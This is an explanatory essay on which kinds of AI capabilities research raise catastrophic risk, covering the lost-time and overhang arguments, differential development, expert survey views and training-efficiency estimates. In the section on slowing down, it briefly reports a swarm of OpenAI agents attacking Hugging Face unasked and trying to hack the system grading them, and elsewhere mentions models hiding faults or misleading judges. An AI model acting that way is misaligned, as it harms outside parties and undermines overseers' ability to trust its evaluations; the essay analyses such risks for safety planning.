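# Which AI capabilities research is most dangerous, and which overlaps safely with alignment work

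## What is capabilities research, and why might some of it be more dangerous?

Capabilities research is work that makes artificial intelligence (AI) systems better at tasks, or cheaper to build at a given level of ability. Safety research is work meant to reduce harm from AI. Alignment is the part of safety research that tries to get a system to pursue the aims its developers or users intend. For example, if the makers of a chatbot that helps with schoolwork find a training method that lets it solve harder algebra problems, that is capabilities research. If they train it to admit that it doesn't know a date instead of making one up, that is alignment. If they add a separate filter that blocks recipes for explosives, that is safety research but not alignment, because the chatbot itself doesn't change.

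The distinction matters most to people who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Their main worry is general AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do (often called AGI, for artificial general intelligence). Most of them think some capabilities research makes a catastrophe more likely, but they disagree about which research and by how much. *Anonymous advice*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, collects replies from 11 of the 22 experts it approached about whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances capabilities. The replies range from near-total opposition to ready approval. Part of the difficulty is that the categories overlap. One of the 11 points out that aligning a language model makes it more useful, so the same project is also capabilities work.

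### How a model is made

Arguments about which research is dangerous often depend on which part of AI development the research improves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides AI development into stages.

Developers start with computation and data. For computation, they need large numbers of specialised chips and the software and infrastructure to run them. The data is a very large collection of text, images and other material from across the internet, which workers clean and filter to remove duplicates and some of the harmful content.

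In pre-training, developers feed this material to a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by adjustable connections. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and whenever it predicts badly, the training algorithm adjusts the connections slightly. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting "base model" has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained to behave in a particular way. Developers track progress by the "loss", which measures how badly the model predicts. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Kaplan is chief science officer at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

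Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It needs less computation but a lot of human labour. Developers may show the model examples of good answers, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can come from people's ratings, or from an automatic check that a sum is right or a program runs. Kaplan notes that reinforcement learning teaches models to write code and solve science problems, and also to be honest and harmless. Capabilities and alignment researchers therefore often work on the same step with the same tools.

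Once trained, a model can use more computation on a hard question by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers also build agents, which are models connected to software that provides memory, a web browser or control of a computer so that they can plan and act over many steps.

For about a decade, most gains came from larger training runs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used. Building a leading system from scratch still costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Research that gets more learning out of each chip during pre-training cuts the cost of every later model whose developers adopt it, while a better memory for agents leaves the underlying model unchanged.

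### The argument from lost time

If general AI arrives before anyone knows how to align it, somebody may run a very powerful system whose aims nobody can vouch for. Research that brings general AI closer and does nothing for alignment leaves less time for safety work.

One of the 80,000 Hours experts illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without a general AI to study and 10 years with one, and humanity has 5 years after general AI is invented before someone does something irreversible. If the work goes at a steady rate, those 5 years cover half of the problem, so researchers have to do the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years at the slower rate. They finish in time if general AI is 12 years away, but not if capabilities research brings it to 8 years away, however useful the new systems are to study.

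This counts against a given piece of research only if several things are true. Misaligned general AI must be capable of disaster. Safety work must be behind capabilities, and some of it must need calendar time that neither money nor later AI can replace. The research must bring general AI forward by enough to matter, and the delay from forgoing it must do more good than harm. Critics mostly reject one of these claims.

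Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia doubt that safety work will fall behind if each company sets its own pace. Zuckerberg argues that companies face "significant liability" for harm, so each has an incentive to move only as fast as it can train models safely (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Huang thinks that market forces already suffice. The liability argument is stronger for ordinary product failures than for a catastrophe that destroys a company along with its customers, since that company could not pay damages. Competition also limits each company's freedom to set its own pace. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but list rivalry, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

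Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a different objection, that the value of extra time depends on which models developers have to study. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that period could neither act coherently in the world nor deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei likens aligning them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. By September 2026 he wanted a slowdown, because he thought current models go wrong in ways that developers could learn from with an extra year or two.

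Some of the 80,000 Hours experts also say that certain alignment methods need capable models to work on. One adds that heavy spending on large models now leaves less room for a spending surge later, which could give the world longer with systems just short of general AI. The expert with the 20-year problem agrees that capable systems will make some alignment work much easier, but says the slow part would remain. These experts disagree about how many early years one year with a very capable system is worth, and none of them offers a measurement. In the worked example, it is worth two. If it were worth ten, the 5 years after the invention would be more than enough, and the early years would hardly matter.

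Others doubt that one person's research moves the date at all. An expert in the same collection counts about 6,000 authors at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so one more adds 1/6,000. This expert exempts big laboratories and funders from the argument. Another expert believes that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that top researchers and engineers single-handedly produce large amounts of the progress. If that is right, the average is a poor guide to the effect of the people whose choices matter most.

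The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to make AI risk a subject of study, now argues that delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would do great harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. Some 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure ageing. Suppose that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if medicine held everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. Let *x* be the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

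The 97% depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If success added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. It also compares launching now with never launching, whereas most people who make the argument from lost time want to wait and then proceed. When Bostrom lets the risk fall as safety work advances, the best delay is usually less than ten years or none at all, and is longer only if the starting risk is very high and safety progress is slow. For many settings, the best course in the paper is to move quickly to general AI and then pause briefly before full deployment, which is nearly the opposite of staying out of capabilities research. But the paper counts only people alive today, and it cites Bostrom's 2003 result that, once future generations count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.

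### Differential development

The argument from lost time treats AI progress as one quantity that goes faster or slower. Bostrom had proposed a less blunt approach two decades earlier in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that nobody can stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, probably, but that societies can still influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. He called the resulting policy "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and protective gear should come before biological weapons. Work that advances attack and defence equally is neutral for security, unless it gives a responsible country a lead.

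*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea for governments, funders and companies. Its precedent is climate policy, where the push for low-emission technologies aims to change when different technologies arrive. Sandbrink and colleagues would speed up defensive and safety technologies, as well as substitutes that do the same job at less risk. The approach requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and be able to shift its timing. They find both sometimes feasible, and present the approach as one of several perspectives.

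For AI research, this means asking what a piece of work speeds up, and relative to what, instead of asking whether it counts as capabilities work. For example, a method might let developers check a model's reasoning more reliably but also make the model slightly better at mathematics. A cautious researcher might drop it as capabilities work, yet it could be well worth pursuing if it advanced oversight by perhaps a year and general AI by a day. By contrast, a cheaper way to pre-train large models helps safety researchers, who study those models, but it helps everyone racing to build them at least as much.

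The comparison is often hard to make. *Safety and General Capabilities*, a short textbook chapter, gives the example of a more capable language model that is better at avoiding harmful answers and, for the same reason, may be better at deceiving people. One of the 80,000 Hours experts argues that even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides the signs of later trouble or persuades a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

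The principle also doesn't settle whether to speed up or slow down AI itself. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth speeding up, because it could help against other threats such as self-replicating nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI is the greatest of these threats can accept the same principle and want AI to come last.

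### Sooner, or more harmful

Research can add to the danger by bringing general AI sooner, which leaves less time to make it safe (acceleration risk). It can also make a system more harmful, regardless of when general AI arrives. Research can pose one of these risks without much of the other, though people often conflate them. A more efficient chip speeds up the whole field without giving any model a dangerous skill. Training a model to break into computer networks does give it a dangerous skill, but may do little to bring general AI closer.

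In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that this requires an existing stronger model, so it cannot directly advance the state of the art. But it can quickly spread powerful abilities, including those copied from closed models.

Amodei gives two reasons for a slowdown, and they divide in the same way. The first is speed. He writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar misalignment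 could have done catastrophic damage. Better alignment would have made those agents less dangerous without changing when general AI arrives, while a six-month delay would have made them less misaligned only if somebody had used the time to improve their alignment.

A developer can also reduce one danger while adding to the other. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI, including what safeguards they install, how carefully they train, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. He says a leading company can pull its rivals towards better practice, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

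### Who has to choose

Researchers choose their projects and employers, and often what to publish. The stakes are modest for most of them. One of the 80,000 Hours experts tells students not to worry because the vast majority of student projects end up mattering very little. This expert is mostly concerned about work that removes a plausible obstacle to general AI. Another warns that people at capabilities labs tend to come to believe that alignment will be fairly easy, in significant part because of motivated reasoning and the wish to fit in.

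Laboratories and funders decide which lines of work grow, so they can't excuse their choices by saying that their individual effect is tiny. People who draft rules have the further problem of choosing what to measure. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan welcomes the proposal but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Reinforcement learning does not affect pre-training loss, so a limit on loss alone would leave companies free to push ahead in post-training, which has produced a growing share of recent gains.

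People also dispute whether laboratories should make this choice at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Amodei's company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei's second essay, two months later, does call for legislation, including placing outside evaluators inside the companies and setting speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

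## How can the risk of a research project be judged?

If some capabilities research is dangerous, researchers need a way to compare the risks of different projects. *Project Proposal*, a post from the time of GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model), criticizes safety researchers for mostly agreeing not to worry about how their work affects capabilities, though nobody has examined the question thoroughly. It warns that this consensus could come from motivated reasoning and groupthink, and proposes that one to four people spend up to two years developing practical guidelines.

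The 2023 survey by 80,000 Hours on jobs that advance capabilities includes a shorter attempt. The organisation approached the 22 people it considered best informed and knew to hold a range of views. It published the 11 replies in full, lightly edited and without names, and thinks they probably represent the range of informed opinion reasonably well. Readers can't tell from them how common each view is, because 80,000 Hours chose people partly for their differences and half of them didn't answer. Readers also can't tell which of the 11 earn a living from capabilities work.

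Most of the replies, which 80,000 Hours numbers, are career advice, but Expert 6 also offers a method for judging the work itself. Expert 6 thinks the simple argument that capabilities work is bad because it brings general AI closer is probably right on average, but too crude to be much use. The expert would ask six questions instead.

### Six questions about a project

*How does it affect when general AI arrives?* Expert 6 worries most about bottleneck work, which removes a plausible obstacle to general AI. The biggest category makes large models that understand the world more efficient to train. It includes better network designs, better chips, less precise but faster arithmetic, and better optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's connections during training. A gain matters less if it depends on the quirks of today's hardware, or if other people are doing much the same work. An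 optimizer that suits any large network could help the whole field for much longer than a trick that speeds up training on one kind of chip, which may be worthless in three years.

Small experiments can understate how much a new algorithm helps. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms do little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Davidson illustrates this with made-up numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ operations, and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A university group that tested it only on small models could honestly conclude that it made little difference.

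*How does it affect what other people do?* An impressive result may persuade others to invest in bottleneck work or to spend more on training large models. It may also draw people into alignment, perhaps depending on how the researchers present it. The same concern can apply to jobs outside research. Expert 1 names fundraising for an AI laboratory and hyping its results as roles that do a great deal for capabilities and teach little that is useful in safety work. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a career review that draws on the survey, adds that one company's progress may push its rivals to race. But companies also compete for the same chips, staff and investors, so one company's growth can hold another back.

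*How does the project affect the speed of change around the time of general AI?* Heavy spending now could prevent a surge later, which would give researchers longer to study systems just short of general AI and institutions longer to adapt. A large training run might therefore do some good even though it brings general AI closer. Expert 6 discounts this benefit, partly because heavy spending usually involves some bottleneck work and partly because some alignment research doesn't need the most capable models.

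*How does it affect the risk of misalignment?* Expert 6 thinks some work makes models more useful without making them more dangerous. The main example is training a language model to follow its users' wishes. This barely improves the underlying model's understanding of the world, which Expert 6 says people generally see as a key driver of misalignment risk. Useful and well-aligned systems could also help with safety research or outcompete misaligned ones. By this test, a project that greatly improves a product can be safer than one that slightly improves the base model.

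That rule is less reliable for later models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly the same pre-training loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had a score of 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pre-training. Even if that's right, those methods can add a lot of ability, so the risk depends on what the later training rewards. Teaching a model to be polite and teaching it to solve hard research problems are both post-training, but they carry different risks.

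*How does it affect alignment research?* Some alignment methods need capable models. In debate, for example, AI systems argue about an answer to help a person judge it, which is of little use if they argue badly. More capable models may also do alignment research themselves, and Expert 6 thinks a lot of bottleneck work may help in one of these ways. But theoretical work doesn't depend much on better models, and neither does a lot of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network. An efficiency gain could therefore help a team that studies debate without helping one that proves theorems.

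*How will people use it, and who will learn about it?* Developers can sometimes remove most or perhaps all of the harm by restricting who uses a result or by not publishing it. Expert 6 warns that these precautions can fail and also keep the result from alignment researchers. Pachocki faced a similar choice over OpenAI's pre-training measurements. He published them, although they give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, because he decided that the industry's need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Experts 3 and 5 treat secrecy as a minimum condition for any capabilities work.

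### Which projects need scrutiny

Expert 6 concludes that bottleneck work is probably harmful on balance if the researchers publish it, "but not obviously so". Expert 6 advises against such work unless it has a clear benefit for alignment or comes with careful precautions, and doesn't consider a chance to learn or advance one's career a good enough reason to do it. Expert 6 doesn't count most academic machine learning as bottleneck work, because it isn't aimed at things like training large models more efficiently.

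Some alignment projects also touch a capabilities bottleneck. Expert 6 tells researchers to discuss these with others before starting, but expects that most should go ahead, because one project with a different aim probably adds very little to capabilities compared with the many projects that pursue them directly.

Work only loosely connected to general AI, such as machine-learning theory or an application to a practical problem, needs less scrutiny. It probably affects mainly the practical problem and the researcher's skills and career.

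The 80,000 Hours review, substantially updated in August 2024, similarly recommends, as a rule of thumb, avoiding work if one of its main effects is to speed up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions. It ranks larger training runs as the biggest source of acceleration, and says that better network designs, other algorithms and better data may also matter a lot. It ranks post-training and applications lower because, it argues, they contribute less to the next generation of models.

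The low rank for post-training looks doubtful now. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was roughly when laboratories turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models appeared, which work through a problem at length before they answer. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the same group, finds strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and again attributes it to reasoning models. Pre-training hasn't become less important, though. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. The stage of training a project belongs to is therefore not enough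 to show that it is harmless.

### The overhang argument

The overhang argument is that spending now prevents a sudden jump later. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* says there is an overhang to the extent that leading laboratories could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by using more computation for training. If a rule limits training while chips accumulate, the laboratories' systems may improve suddenly once the rule ends.

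Suppose a laboratory improves its models by one step a year and then stops for two years. If it later resumes at the old rate, it stays two steps behind where it would have been, and the world has gained two years. If it instead catches up almost at once, safety researchers lose the time they would have had with the intermediate models. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between these extremes but doesn't know where.

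Full catch-up after a pause is unlikely, partly because laboratories learn from each training run. A run of 10²⁸ operations goes better if they did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investment, staff and data for the next ones, and a pause would reduce all of these. A jump would occur only if the restriction ended suddenly or somebody evaded it.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, written in August 2023, replies more generally that a pause delays dangerous systems and the overhang is a side effect, so the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the side effect is larger. It argues that a pause would also slow investment in chips, research and infrastructure, and that fewer people would enter the field. Laboratories would need time to catch up afterwards. If that took two years, and the last stretch before superintelligence would have lasted two years without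 a pause, safety researchers would lose little or no time with the most informative models. They would lose a lot only if laboratories caught up in months.

The same post concedes that a sharp jump is more likely if a pause holds back only one input while everything else continues. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines such a proposal, the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep building computing capacity. Capacity would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about 5 times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would go 5 × 5 = 25 times faster, and what would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the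 explosion would go about 600 times faster, and the same progress would take less than a day.

Forethought sympathises with the plan but leans towards pausing the growth of hardware first. A similar problem weakens OpenAI's use of the overhang argument. The company has said that developing and releasing AI quickly gives society more time to adapt, but the 80,000 Hours review points out that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also pursuing large ventures to build computing capacity. That adds to the overhang that fast development is supposed to use up.

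Expert 6 was discussing whether to spend more on training now, not whether to pause. The benefit of spending more is also uncertain. In *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, earlier investment doesn't change the top speed of the transition if investment would have reached its maximum before general AI arrives anyway. If general AI arrives first, extra investment makes the transition significantly faster, the opposite of what Expert 6 hopes for. The model treats unused gains in software efficiency as the largest overhang, so the result may not hold if spare computing capacity matters more.

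Spending may also matter less to the pace of AI progress than it did in 2023. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a comment by a pseudonymous forum user, backslashN (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that most of its frontier models used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and worries that international agreements based on monitoring large computing clusters would miss training runs of that size. The figure also suggests that companies can build more capable models without ever larger training runs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the evidence from Anthropic as showing that AI has already at least doubled the company's rate of progress. If AI's own contribution to research determines the pace of progress near general AI, spending the money early will do little to smooth the transition.

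The overhang argument gives better grounds for lowering the estimated harm of acceleration than for counting acceleration as a benefit. Suppose some research makes today's AI a year more advanced but brings general AI forward by only six months, because later progress is slower. The harm is half what it first appeared, but safety researchers have still lost six months. The argument is even weaker for a more efficient training method, which doesn't use up anyone's budget and makes each dollar spent in a later surge produce more progress.

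### Four projects

The table applies the six questions to four invented projects. The first is an optimizer that trains large models to the same standard with a third less computation. The second trains a chatbot by having people compare pairs of answers and rewarding the chatbot for producing the kind they prefer. The third is a debate project, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers while a person judges. The fourth is a model that forecasts rainfall from satellite images.

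| Question | Better optimizer | Preference training | AI-assisted debate | Weather model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does general AI arrive? | Sooner, because large models cost less to train | Little direct change | Little change, unless the training also improves general reasoning | Almost no change |
| What do other people do? | Rivals copy it and look for similar gains | A popular chatbot could attract a lot of investment | More people may work on alignment | Weather services may invest in similar models |
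| How fast is change near general AI? | Unclear: it may prompt spending now, but a later surge would also go further | Slightly slower, if sales lead to more spending now | Little effect | No effect |
| How likely is misalignment? | More likely, if understanding improves faster than alignment | Less likely, unless the chatbot merely learns to hide its faults | Less likely if honest arguments win, more likely if models learn to mislead judges | No real change |
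| Does it help alignment research? | Yes, where experiments need capable models | Yes, as a basis for more advanced methods | Yes, that is its purpose | Very little |
| Does secrecy help? | Yes, but alignment researchers outside the company lose the benefit | Somewhat, but other developers lose a way to align their models | Usually not, because other developers need the method | No |

Only the weather model is easy to judge. The optimizer brings general AI closer, but it also gives alignment researchers better models for the same money. Preference training changes the base model little, but it could speed up the field more than the optimizer does if the chatbot succeeds commercially. Debate looks good by most criteria, but a version that taught models to reason much better would need the same scrutiny as the optimizer.

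Expert 6 doesn't say how much weight each question should get, and the weights can decide the verdict. Suppose that general AI is 60 months away and the optimizer brings it forward by one month. Alignment researchers then have 59 months instead of 60, so they get the same amount done if cheaper models make their work about 1.7% faster throughout, which seems easy to achieve. But if only a tenth of alignment work benefits from better models, that tenth has to go about 17% faster. Somebody who thinks the most important alignment work is theoretical will probably reject the optimizer, while somebody who thinks experiments matter more may accept it. Expert 6 acknowledges that the advice is sensitive to this judgement.

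Other experts in the survey consider effects that the six questions mostly leave out. Expert 4 suggests that if general AI comes sooner, fewer developers may be building it at the critical time, which would be good, but people who worry about AI would have less time to reach influential positions. Expert 11 thinks the most important thing people can influence is whether the first two to five laboratories to build transformative AI can deal with each other and the public in good faith. This expert would find it acceptable for someone to take a capabilities job at a major laboratory if that person, without deceiving anyone, made the laboratory think a rival was 1% less likely to turn against it. A reduction of 0.1% might be too small. Either figure would be hard to measure, but the example shows that a person's influence on a laboratory could matter more than their research there.

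### Is the line too unclear to use?

Expert 8 doubts that the distinction between safety and capabilities should guide most decisions. The expert says that it makes sense in the abstract and that funders and large laboratories should pay attention to it, but that in practice it is "so fuzzy as to often not be useful". Interpretability research could advance both safety and capabilities, as could work on robustness (keeping systems working under difficult conditions) and on how well systems handle situations unlike their training data.

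Expert 8 also points out that several years before the survey, many safety researchers treated interpretability and the alignment of existing models as peripheral, but by 2023 many of them regarded both as valuable long-term bets. Expert 8 expects the same to happen with other subjects that now look like capabilities work, including security, human-AI interaction and continuous learning, in which a system keeps learning from new experience. Expert 8 therefore thinks people who worry about AI should work in many more areas of machine learning.

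Expert 6 agrees that the label "capabilities" is a poor guide to whether a project is good or bad. The six questions are meant to replace the label, so its vagueness is not an objection to them. A reader can see that the optimizer is much more likely than the weather model to bring general AI closer without deciding whether both are "capabilities research".

The history is a more serious problem for Expert 6, because if researchers failed to foresee which subjects would help alignment, they may be wrong about that now too. But people can also fail to foresee what will speed up general AI, as the low ranking of post-training suggests, so poor foresight does not justify less caution about capabilities. The two experts would probably disagree about continuous learning. Expert 8 recommends expertise in it because alignment may one day depend on it. Expert 6 would first ask whether it removes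 an obstacle to general AI, and if so would want a clear alignment benefit or careful precautions before anyone worked on it.

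## Why is training efficiency often ranked as the most dangerous?

Expert 6's biggest category of bottleneck work is research that makes large, knowledgeable models cheaper to train. People who rank this research as most dangerous usually do so because the gain applies to every later model, including models built by any rival that learns the method.

To compare such a gain with a bigger training run, researchers use a quantity called effective compute:

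*effective compute = computation × algorithmic efficiency*

Computation is the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. Algorithmic efficiency is how much ability those operations yield, relative to a base year whose methods count as 1. Suppose 2026 methods need a sixth as many operations as 2025 methods to get the same result. With 2025 as the base year, a 2026 run of 10²⁵ operations then has an effective compute of 6 × 10²⁵. A developer still using the 2025 methods would have to pay for six times as many operations to get an equally capable model.

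### Where the gains come from

The largest known gain came from replacing one network design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), with another, the transformer. LSTMs, which many language models used before 2017, read text one piece at a time and carry forward a running memory, while transformers compare many pieces of text at once. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at the scale of 2017 training runs, a transformer needed about 1/77 as much computation as an LSTM.

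Other gains don't require changing the network's design. A better optimizer reaches the same loss in fewer steps, though the choice of optimizer made less than a twofold difference in experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Developers can also divide a training budget better between a larger network and more data. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule is to increase both in proportion, whereas an earlier rule favoured larger networks.

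Better data may matter more than any of these tweaks. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of model recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. On ten fairly easy tests, newer data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold.

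Hardware increases the other factor in the formula, because a better chip does more operations per dollar. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that machine learning chips doubled their computation per dollar about every two years. Less precise arithmetic gave a further gain of up to tenfold. A chip that stores each number in 8 or 16 bits instead of 32 can handle more numbers at once, and neural networks tolerate the rounding.

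Developers can combine these gains, but the total is smaller than the separate gains predict. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate effects of the changes they tested and expected a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, but they measured 7.9-fold with all the changes in place. Some improvements appear to fix the same weakness, so a change added to many others helps less than a test of that change alone suggests.

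### How fast is efficiency improving?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They first needed a single scale of ability, because old models fail new tests completely and new models get nearly full marks on old ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model received a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and the gap between the two predicts the score. They then assumed that

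*capability = k × ln(computation) + b*

where *k* is how much capability rises with computation and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share their data and algorithms. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who wanted no extra capability could therefore have lowered the logarithm of computation by 0.297 / 0.168 = 1.77 each year, and e^1.77 is about 6.

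The answer depends heavily on *k*, and each family had only four models. Two of the families imply an improvement of about four- or fivefold a year, and the third implies about twentyfold. The full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold figure but found no strong reason to drop it.

Anthropic also attributes most of its own models' progress to efficiency. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities, although computation may still be the most important resource for research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that people often overestimate the computation behind the company's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Many of the company's models released in 2026 used far fewer than the 10²⁶ operations that backslashN mentioned, though someone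 replying to that comment notes that the strongest models may have used more.

The pace may also have changed since Ho and colleagues collected their data in 2025. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before. Bigger runs also lower the loss, so we can't derive a new rate of efficiency improvement from that speed-up. But if better methods caused much of it, the estimate of six is now too low.

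A different measurement tracks the cost of using a model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, explain that the figure comes from the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks, which cover mathematics, science and games such as chess. The result varies a lot with the test: *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 3.2-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another.

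The 13-fold figure is a poor guide to acceleration risk because a company can make answers cheaper, for example by distilling a large model into a small one, without making its next large model cheaper to train. The sixfold figure is less certain, but it measures training efficiency.

### What is a 10% gain worth?

Suppose a team finds a training method that gives 10% more effective compute from the same run. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the trend takes *t* years to produce the same gain, where 6ᵗ = 1.1. That is ln(1.1) / ln(6) = 0.053 years, or about 19 days.

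| Yearly growth in efficiency | 10% gain | Optimizer that saves a third of the computation | 7.2-fold breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 32 days | 135 days | 656 days |
| 6-fold | 19 days | 83 days | 402 days |
| 20-fold | 12 days | 49 days | 241 days |

The 7.2-fold column uses an earlier estimate of the transformer's contribution. A single discovery saves less time when the field is already progressing quickly.

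The calculation assumes that growth is steady, that the leading developers adopt the method at once, and that it works as well on their models as it did in the test. It also assumes that the method adds to other improvements instead of replacing one of them, and that nobody else would have found it soon. If any of the last three assumptions fails, the true figure is lower.

If general AI needs a certain amount of effective compute, 19 days of algorithmic progress would bring it forward by less than 19 days, because developers also use more computation every year. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Together with sixfold growth in efficiency, that makes effective compute grow almost 25-fold a year, so the 10% gain brings general AI forward by about 11 days.

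Every later model arrives 11 days sooner, but the lead doesn't grow to 22 days the following year, because a gain that carries over to later models shifts the schedule only once. The exception would be a gain that also speeds up the search for further gains, for example by improving AI systems that do research.

Even so, 19 days is a lot for one project. The 80,000 Hours expert who counted 6,000 authors at NeurIPS credited each with 1/6,000 of the field's progress, or about an hour and a half per year. The 19 days from a 10% gain in the training efficiency of leading models is about 300 times as much.

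### Wider access and a higher frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown analyse who benefits when training becomes cheaper. They write performance as *p = fₐ(fₕ(i))*, where *fₕ* turns an investment of *i* dollars into a number of operations and *fₐ* turns those operations into performance. Better hardware improves *fₕ*, and better algorithms improve *fₐ*.

Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance. Suppose one company can spend $1 billion on a training run, another can spend $10 million, and efficiency rises tenfold. The smaller company can now train a model that would have cost $100 million, and the larger one can train a model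 that would have cost $10 billion. Both can train better models than before, and the larger company can still spend 100 times as much on its model.

Pilz and colleagues conclude that the developers that spend the most will probably be the first to encounter dangerous abilities, such as designing biological weapons or evading human control. Other developers reach the same abilities later, as costs fall. An efficiency gain therefore makes the first dangerous model arrive sooner and shortens the time before many people can build one.

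That interval can be short. If algorithmic progress makes training six times more efficient each year, a developer with a hundredth of the leader's budget can match the leader's current models in about two and a half years. People who only want to run a model wait less, because someone else has already paid for the training. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Pilz and colleagues note that releasing a model's parameters is irreversible.

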